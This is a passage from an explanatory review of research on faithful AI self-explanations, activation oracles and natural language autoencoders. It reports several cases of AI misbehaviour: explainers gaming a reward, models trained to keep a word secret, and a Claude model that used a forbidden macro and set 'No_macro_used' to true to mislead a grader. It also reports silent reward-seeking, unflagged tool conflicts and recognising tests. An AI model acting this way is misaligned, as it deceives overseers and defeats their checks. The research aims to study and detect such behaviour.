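The word-naming style generalized best. Training the larger model to name words for sentiment raised its score by 7 percentage points on pairs of sentences and by 4 points on news topics. It also did better when it could name several words, and when it had to hide or replace a word instead. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

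However, training may have changed the models' answers as well as their explanations. After the larger model learned to name words for news topics, its accuracy at classifying those topics fell from 82% to 60%. A less certain classifier may change its answer more easily after any edit, which would raise the score even if the explanations were no better. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the trained explanations help an observer predict the model.

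*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2026) also builds training data from attribution scores, but finds that supervised training does not produce gains comparable to those from training on preferences between better and worse explanations. The two studies use different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Is a predictive explanation faithful?

Suppose the cow classifier responds to the texture of grass, and an explainer writes, "This is a cow because the ground is green." In every test photo, the ground is green exactly where there is grass. The explanation is false, but it gets the highest possible score because an observer who believes it predicts every answer correctly.

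A photo of dry, brown grass would reveal the mistake. Mayne and colleagues' method might never include one, because it takes its counterfactuals from real records and so preserves many of the coincidences in them. Editing the photo could separate colour from texture, but might produce an image unlike any in the classifier's training data.

Testing an explanation on more inputs can't always show whether it describes how a network computes its outputs. For example, one network does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform, and its answers are the same as those from adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. An explanation that the network adds and keeps the remainder would predict all its outputs. It would describe the function correctly, but not the steps the network uses to compute it.

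Training on a score makes the gap between prediction and faithfulness more worrying, because the explainer may learn to raise its score in ways its designers didn't intend. Cheah and colleagues checked for two such shortcuts and found that their models did not copy more of the question but did write shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention a harmless insertion.

Their published examples suggest another problem. One question asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one option, and a trained model chose a different option, which was that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation was that Remy would continue without worrying about accuracy or about being "organized in a tutorially fashion". The model earned the full reward for mentioning the word, although it contradicted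 its own answer and didn't say that the word had affected that answer. In another example, the inserted word was "smilingly". The untrained Qwen model discussed whether the person was smiling, but it earned no reward because the automatic check did not count "smiling" as a mention.

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) trained language models to write explanations that support their answers more strongly. The consistency score rose by between 43% and 292%, but faithfulness improved by at most 9.7%. *Truthful or Fabricated?* found that training on preferences can even reduce faithfulness, because the reward model also scores whether an explanation is appropriate and cannot check it against the language model's decision process.

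Testing with a second metric offers some protection, but *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially about the same explanations. User studies, such as those for OPeX, are more convincing evidence that the text is useful, though people could also have predicted the cow classifier's output from "the ground is green".

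Mayne and colleagues defend simulatability by arguing that people value explanations mainly for helping them predict how a model behaves on similar inputs. They define a faithful explanation as one that helps with this. Poché and colleagues agree that prediction is valuable but treat it as a measure of usefulness, separate from faithfulness. Their view seems better, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

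The reply is weaker when the inputs change. In a dry summer, "the ground is green" would stop predicting the cow classifier's answers, while an explanation that mentioned the texture of grass would still predict them. Mayne and colleagues also tested models with no obvious incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether the gains would persist if a model had a reason to hide its criteria.

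## Whether an explanation draws on the network's own internals

In Mayne and colleagues' tests, an explanation borrowed from a different model helped observers about nine tenths as much as the model's own. The remaining tenth may come from privileged access, an advantage in explaining a network that comes from its internals and is not available from its inputs and outputs alone. To test for it, researchers train two explainers on the same facts about a target network. One explainer starts as a copy of the target and the other starts as a different model. The argument then runs as follows:

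1. Both explainers learn from the same questions about the target and the same answers.
2. The copy answers new questions about the target more accurately.
3. The other explainer is at least as capable in general.
4. The copy's advantage must therefore come from the weights it shares with the target.
5. So the copy inspects its own computation when it explains.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because shared weights can help without any inspection. Suppose the target stores the amount of grass in the first number of an activation and the size of the animal in the second, while the other model stores them in the opposite order. Given the activation (6, 2), the copy can immediately interpret the 6 as a lot of grass, while the other model has to learn from examples to swap the numbers. The copy does better because its representations match the target's, and any third model with the same order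 would do just as well. A copy also tends to give the same answers as the target, so it can predict the target's answer by answering the question itself.

### Describing what a feature encodes

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on three kinds of question: what a feature encodes, what happens when someone changes an internal activation, and whether part of the input affected the answer. They trained the explainers with the same kind of text loss as the *e-SNLI* networks, but the correct answers came from measurements on the target or from automated labelling, not from reasons written by people. Training changes only the explainer's weights, not the target's.

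The target model for the feature questions was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took directions from sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. They used labels that a language model had written for Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, as the correct answers. They inserted each direction into the explainer's input in place of a word and trained the explainer to write its label. They held back 1,550 features for testing.

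A language model judged how closely each new description matched the catalogue's label. Because the labels can be wrong, the researchers also used a score that doesn't depend on them:

score = corr_t(h_t · v, â_t(E))

Here h_t · v is how active the direction v is on token t, and â_t(E) is how active another model, the simulator, predicts it to be, given the description E. The score is the correlation between the two across the tokens of a text. It also works for whole activations and for differences between two activations, neither of which the explainers were trained on.

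The table multiplies all scores by 100. The second column shows how similar each explainer's activations are to the target's on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Match with labels | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
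| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared conversion | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | – | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | – | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The copy beat both Qwen and a Llama model almost nine times its size, so general capability does not explain its advantage. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same design and similar training, did as well as the copy, as expected under the objection if matching representations are enough.

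Results from the 70B model give further support. Its activations have twice as many numbers as the target's, so it needs a conversion step. Training this step in advance to line up the two models' activations raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, although the explainer was no more a copy of the target than before. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the copy matched 43.5% of the labels' content, while a version of Gemma fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 57.1%.

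Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that similar activations lead to better descriptions, and they still count the result as privileged access. That fits the definition, since the advantage comes from internals, but the result gives no reason to think that the model examines itself.

For the same reason, the copy needs less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in all, the copy reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. A different model such as Qwen has to learn how the target encodes things before it can describe them, and 32,000 examples were not enough for that.

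The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and blamed the explainer for just over a quarter of them and poor labels for more than 40%. In one case, the catalogue described a feature as technical terms about computing, while the explainer described it as phrases that compare or contrast ideas. The feature was active on phrases like "rather than".

### Predicting the effect of a change

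In the other two tasks, the explainer predicts what would happen if someone intervened on the target. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. Li, Guo and colleagues gave the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. They then replaced the activation of one token, across a quarter of the layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the prompt, the location of the change and the inserted activation, and had to predict whether the target's answer would change and what the new answer would be. The researchers chose the examples so that the answer changed about half the time.

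In the hint task, the researchers added a line such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. They ran the target with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed its answer. The explainer saw the question with the hint and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. For Qwen, there were 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions.

The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right. The researchers also trained some explainers without giving them the inserted activation.

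| Target | Explainer | Patching | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, without the activation | 59.9% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, without the activation | 45.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the result can't be due to one model simply being the better explainer. Both models also needed training, without which neither got more than 9% right on either task. The hint changed Qwen's answer on about two thirds of the questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

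The patching question is about internals, but the explainers made little use of the activation they received. Without it, the self-explainers' scores fell by only three or four percentage points, and they still did better than a different model that had it. Most of their advantage must therefore come from their weights and the text of the prompt. A copy of Qwen may contain information about how strongly Qwen associates Paris with France, and so about how easily patching will change the answer.

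Because the hint task is about behaviour, a copy of Qwen can often succeed by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. A stronger comparison would be with another model that had first been trained to imitate Qwen's answers. If the copy still did better, shared answers could not fully explain its advantage.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

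Training a model to explain itself also changes the answers it gives, as happened to Doi and colleagues' larger model. Explanations based on the original model's behaviour may then be false of the trained one. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, measured what happens in this case. They trained Qwen3 8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging the behaviour from changing:

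L = −log p(e | q) + λ KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation e in answer to the question q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities p₀ and the current model's probabilities p for the answer y to an input x. The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the current model's answers close to the original's.

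They used three tasks, the first of which was the hint task. In the second, the model judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong, with or without an instruction that framed the story. In the third, it decided whether to refuse a request, with or without a stated role for the user, such as kindergarten teacher. In each task, the explanation states whether removing the extra text would change the model's response, and if so, to what.

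Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B in both cases, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that had only memorized its training targets would still predict a change.

The trained models mostly described their current behaviour. On the hint task, their explanations matched this behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the explanations favoured the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, because the explanation changes along with the behaviour.

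The new behaviour might just have been easier to describe. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and on correct explanations of its behaviour. This copy is close to the stronger rival described above, since it also learned to imitate the answers. It explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time. The changed model explained itself more accurately, though it had never trained on explanations of its new behaviour.

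### When the coupling appears

The effect depends on how well the training explanations fit the model's behaviour while it learns. When Guo and colleagues set λ to zero, the model's behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. A λ of 0.005 was enough to reverse this.

They then controlled the fit directly by writing new explanations at every training step, with a chosen share true of the current model and the rest false. When at least 70% were true, the model described its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, it described both poorly. The model's answers matched the original's only about half the time regardless of the share, so the quality of its explanations did not depend on staying close to the original model. The experiment partly tests tolerance to noise, because above the threshold most of the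 training explanations already described the current behaviour.

The explanations used in training need not come from the same model, which gives the work its practical interest. The researchers replaced some or all of Qwen's recorded explanations with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The trained Qwen still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's or the original Qwen's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69% when all the explanations came from Llama.

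This is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold of 70%. The trained model's answers matched Llama's only about 55% of the time, so many of the explanations it was trained on must have been wrong about it. Perhaps false explanations that follow another model's habits do less harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their account, which they regard as incomplete, when they varied the learning rate.

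They looked inside the model as well. They took two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint would change the answer and one where it wouldn't, and swapped activations between them at one layer and token at a time. For each swap they measured how far the answer moved towards that of the other question:

shift = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_other − ℓ_before)

Each ℓ is the score the model gives an output before it turns scores into probabilities. A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the other question's result. The shift in the explanation is measured the same way. Across layers and tokens, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term of the loss.

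Some correlation is unavoidable, because the model reads the same question and hint before it answers or explains. The increase from 0.53 to 0.89 is therefore more informative, and suggests that the coupled model uses much of the same computation to answer and to explain. The explanations describe only behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that the model has full access to its internals.

### Planting a habit and asking about it

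Researchers can give a model a new habit and test whether it can describe that habit without practising the description. Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense multiple-choice questions about invented things, so that the model could have no existing views on the answers. They trained Qwen to answer these questions while it learned to explain its behaviour on ordinary ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, though it had never trained on explanations of them. A Qwen model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted these answers no better than chance, so the first model's explanations must have drawn on what it had learned from the new answers.

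On nonsense questions it had not seen, the model explained itself correctly 79.8% of the time. Its answers to these questions without a hint were close to random, and no fact about the world could have helped it predict them. The model may have produced the answer it was about to describe, which would reliably predict its behaviour but would not explain how the behaviour arises.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 500 questions to begin its replies with randomly chosen words, then asked, "What will my first word likely be?" The model learned to name the planted words without any training on questions about itself. But a model that has learned to begin its replies with a certain word may begin this reply with it too, and so answer correctly even if it has no information about the habit. The researchers also asked about the second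 word, where this problem is less direct. They restricted the output to the 50 possible words, which made a lucky answer more likely.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and co-authors planted a more abstract property, the weights a model gives to different considerations when it makes a decision. Li, Guo and colleagues class that work with studies of whether models can describe their own outputs. This seems right, because anyone who saw enough of the model's choices could estimate the weights without looking inside it. An accurate report of the weights shows that the model can describe a pattern in its decisions, but it doesn't show which activations produce that pattern.

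### How activation oracles work

An activation oracle is meant to describe internals directly, and it accepts questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one as follows:

1. They run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
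3. At an early layer of the oracle, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. They train the oracle to give the known answer.

The recorded activation v may be much longer than the oracle's own activation h, so they rescale it before adding it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length ‖h‖ is 5. If v is (0, 10), the formula shortens v to (0, 5), and the oracle continues with (3, 9).

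The oracle starts as a copy of the target, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about hidden instructions that the target received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, since the correct answer is the text itself.

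The researchers tested the oracles on models that withhold information. In one test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to help a user guess a secret word without using it. They recorded activations while the model responded to a request for the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

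These tests are more demanding than asking about the tone of a text, because the secret word is not in the text. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle, which looks inside the model, did worse than a method that used only the model's outputs. In that method, researchers got the model to complete a phrase such as "The secret is".

### Taking the activations away

An oracle that correctly describes a film review as positive may not have learned anything about the target, because it could reconstruct the review from the activations and then judge the sentiment itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to evaluating oracles, since a model that only reconstructs the text can do as well as one that reads what the target computed.

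Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explanations draw on the target's internals by giving the explainer the target's input text instead of its activations. If the explainer did equally well, the test could not show that the activations had contributed anything beyond the text. They applied this control to two methods that came before Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training the model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the explainer, using the questions about hidden instructions that Karvonen and colleagues later included in their training data.

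The questions, such as which currency a country has or which sport an athlete plays, came from benchmarks used in earlier studies. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six such topics.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average. The researchers then showed that reconstructing the input text could plausibly explain LIT's performance. They trained a separate model to recover the input from Llama's activations and gave the imperfect result to an ordinary Llama model, which answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT. LIT's success on these questions is therefore not evidence that it does anything other than reconstruct the text, though the result doesn't prove that it works this way.

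A fair test needs questions that cannot be answered from the input text. The researchers therefore invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The explainer never saw these biographies, so it could answer reliably only by finding the facts in the target's activations. The researchers made three versions of the biographies: one in which each person's attributes matched the associations of their name, one in which the attributes were shuffled among the people, and one in which both the names and the attributes were made up.

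| Attributes of the invented people | Country correct, LIT | Country correct, Patchscopes | Country correct, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version shows that LIT was mostly guessing from the name, although in the first row it appears to have gained a great deal from the activations. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the explainers' answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

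In the opposite case, the researchers trained a LIT explainer on made-up biographies that the target had never seen, then gave it the target's activations for the names in them. The explainer's answers still matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so it was describing its own knowledge as if it were the target's.

It is less clear that the methods missed information they could have found, because the facts may have been hard for any method to read from the target's activations. In a later version with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe trained directly on those activations identified the right value only 18% to 38% of the time.

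The zero scores may also not apply to newer oracles. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs can recover biographical facts fine-tuned into a model, which they attribute to more varied training. LIT also scored only 0% to 20% on the six topics when the explainer was Ministral and the target was Llama. This agrees with the evidence from feature descriptions that explainers depend on representations like the target's.

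### Words an oracle learns not to name

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at uncovering what that model hides, even if matching the target helps in other cases.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave helpful clues, and others had learned to refuse requests for the word. The researchers then used Karvonen and colleagues' method to train one oracle on the activations of ordinary Qwen and each of the others on those of a copy with a secret. All the oracles started from ordinary Qwen, so none had learned to keep a word secret.

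For copies that gave clues and had trained only on the word game, the results were:

| The oracle learned from | Exact word | Exact word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on ordinary Qwen scored high, which shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the word. Some of this information may have come from clues in the model's response, because the researchers recorded activations while the model was responding. If the oracle reconstructed a description of something green on a branch, it could guess "leaf". But it also did well when the copies produced controlled or uninformative text, so these clues cannot fully explain its success.

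Each oracle had trouble mainly with the word from its own training. The researchers confirmed this with a model that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", while an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. With models that had learned to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

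A likely reason is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle was trained on. The trace didn't help answer questions about the tone of a conversation or the next few tokens, so the oracle could reduce its errors by learning to ignore it. A cow classifier could likewise learn to ignore grass if every photo showed the same lawn, with or without a cow.

Bersia and Gaintseva investigated where the information was lost. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations at a late layer could still identify the word, with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance. However, the probe may detect which fine-tuned model the activations came from instead of the word itself, which weakens this evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for similar probes on the secret-keeping models.

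They also removed the changes that training had made to the oracle, a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the secret word the most, while removing them from early layers did not help. Evidently, a trace of the word had reached the oracle's middle layers, where the changes from training kept it from affecting the answer. The oracle was often confident in a different word, so its answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

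## Describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt from the text

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden instruction was. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this limit by training two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description's score.

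The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like PCA and sparse autoencoders, it compresses an activation into a code from which the activation can be approximately recovered. For PCA, the code is a short list of numbers; for a sparse autoencoder, it is a set of active features that someone still has to name; and for an NLA, it is a few paragraphs of English.

### The two models and their score

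The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the language model under study. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one word's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer writes several short passages about the activation. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads these passages. A learned conversion step turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

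Training minimizes the average squared error of this estimate:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. E means the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 means the text did not improve on that guess, and an FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect.

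Suppose the target produces only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about cows and (0, 1) for texts about boats. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor rebuilds them as (0.92, 0.39) and (0.39, 0.92), the squared error for each is 0.08² + 0.39², or about 0.16. The FVE is then 1 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.68.

FVE doesn't show which information the text has lost. A description could have an FVE of 0.68 and still leave out a small part of the activation that determines the model's answer.

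### One training step

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations that the target produced while reading ordinary text.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description, and the software measures the squared error.
4. The software adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce this error. This is ordinary regression, with the description as the input and the original activation as the correct answer.
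5. The software adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make descriptions with small errors more likely.

The last step needs reinforcement learning because words are discrete choices, as they were for the bird explainer. The reward is the negative of the squared error, r = −‖h − AR(z)‖². Suppose three descriptions of one activation give squared errors of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.22. Their rewards are −0.10, −0.16 and −0.22, with an average of −0.16. GRPO, the algorithm the researchers use for open models, then makes the first description more likely and the third less likely. Neither update needs a person to say what the activation means.

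Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of while preparing their paper. It also trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor together, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023.

### Why training begins with summaries

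Training was unstable when the researchers started from plain copies of the target. The copies had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each text. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

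Opus is prompted to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next, rather than to write an ordinary summary. One text about Korean history breaks off mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow.

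The warm start usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the main training raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. The researchers add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start. The readable English therefore comes from the warm-start summaries and the penalty.

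The summaries matter for faithfulness because Opus wrote them without seeing any activation. They are guesses about what a model might be computing. An NLA begins by imitating these guesses, much as the *e-SNLI* networks imitated human reasons, and later training corrects the text only where a change helps the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

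### Does a better score mean a better description?

The researchers tested whether descriptions included information they could expect an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. On five such tests, descriptions of activations from three Claude models improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test. The researchers point out that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore be used to compare stages of training, but not to show that a description contains anything beyond the text. The questions used to test earlier explainers had the same problem.

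In a follow-up experiment, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3 8B that received only the last 12 tokens the target had read, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of the Claude NLAs, although the models and layers differ. An FVE of this size therefore doesn't by itself show that a description reports anything the network computed.

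An NLA could therefore score well by quoting the input. Its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens, so it cannot copy a long input in full, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes repeat whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA repeated only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average. The average rose to 11.2 when the verbalizer received activations from 12 positions at once.

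### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An intervention can test whether the contents of a description matter to the target's behaviour. The researchers edit the description, rebuild one activation from the original text and one from the edited text, and take the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then steer the target by adding this difference to its activation h:

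h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for "rabbit" and the second for "mouse". If the original text gives (0.9, 0.4) and the edited text gives (0.6, 0.8), Δ is (−0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.4).

The first test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

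Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning rhymes.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second test avoids this problem because its edit didn't specify whether to answer with an odd or even number. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after steering with a random vector.

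Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model may therefore respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. Steering would then have the same effect whether the activation encodes a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

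The steering tests are good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions the target responds to, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original words were true. The steering vector depends only on the two texts given to the reconstructor, and a researcher could write both by hand. Researchers could test whether steering depends on accuracy by editing a detail that the verbalizer had invented. If that steered the model as well as editing an accurate detail, successful steering could not confirm a description.

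The second test is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers had trouble reproducing this behaviour through Claude's public interface.

### Looking for a hidden code

Two models that train together might develop a private code. The reconstructor would then rebuild the activation from odd word choices or spacing instead of the description's meaning, even if the description looked sensible to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change keeps the meaning but should damage a code that depends on wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

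Two other changes, removing contradictory statements and cutting the description to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. Both remove information, so the drops aren't evidence of a code, but they do show that the reconstructor uses material a reader might consider clutter.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, independently reached the same conclusion with an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5 7B. Having another model reword a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with a description of an activation from a different conversation. The rewording model also came from the Qwen family, so it might have preserved some patterns that the NLA relied on, but the French translations of Claude's descriptions make it unlikely that this NLA relied on a code in the exact wording either.

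Because the descriptions aren't written in a code, the reconstructor relies mostly on their meaning. They may still be false, since a false statement can bring the reconstructor close to the right activation.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

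The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to use it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to treat the users as speakers of another language on almost no evidence. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

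The case is persuasive because the training data provided a check independent of the NLA, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour those examples caused. Retraining without them would show this, as it did for Chen and colleagues' poisoned digits.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method based on sparse autoencoder features also indicated that it had computed the answer beforehand. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

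During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader. It had been told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions mentioned a grader, though the model's output did not. The line of code is suspicious on its own, and the descriptions add a possible motive that is much harder to verify. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar use of descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

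All these cases come from Anthropic, and outside researchers can't repeat them because the company doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models.

### Recognising a test without saying so

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Researchers usually look in the model's output for statements that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs of this recognition in the NLA's descriptions.

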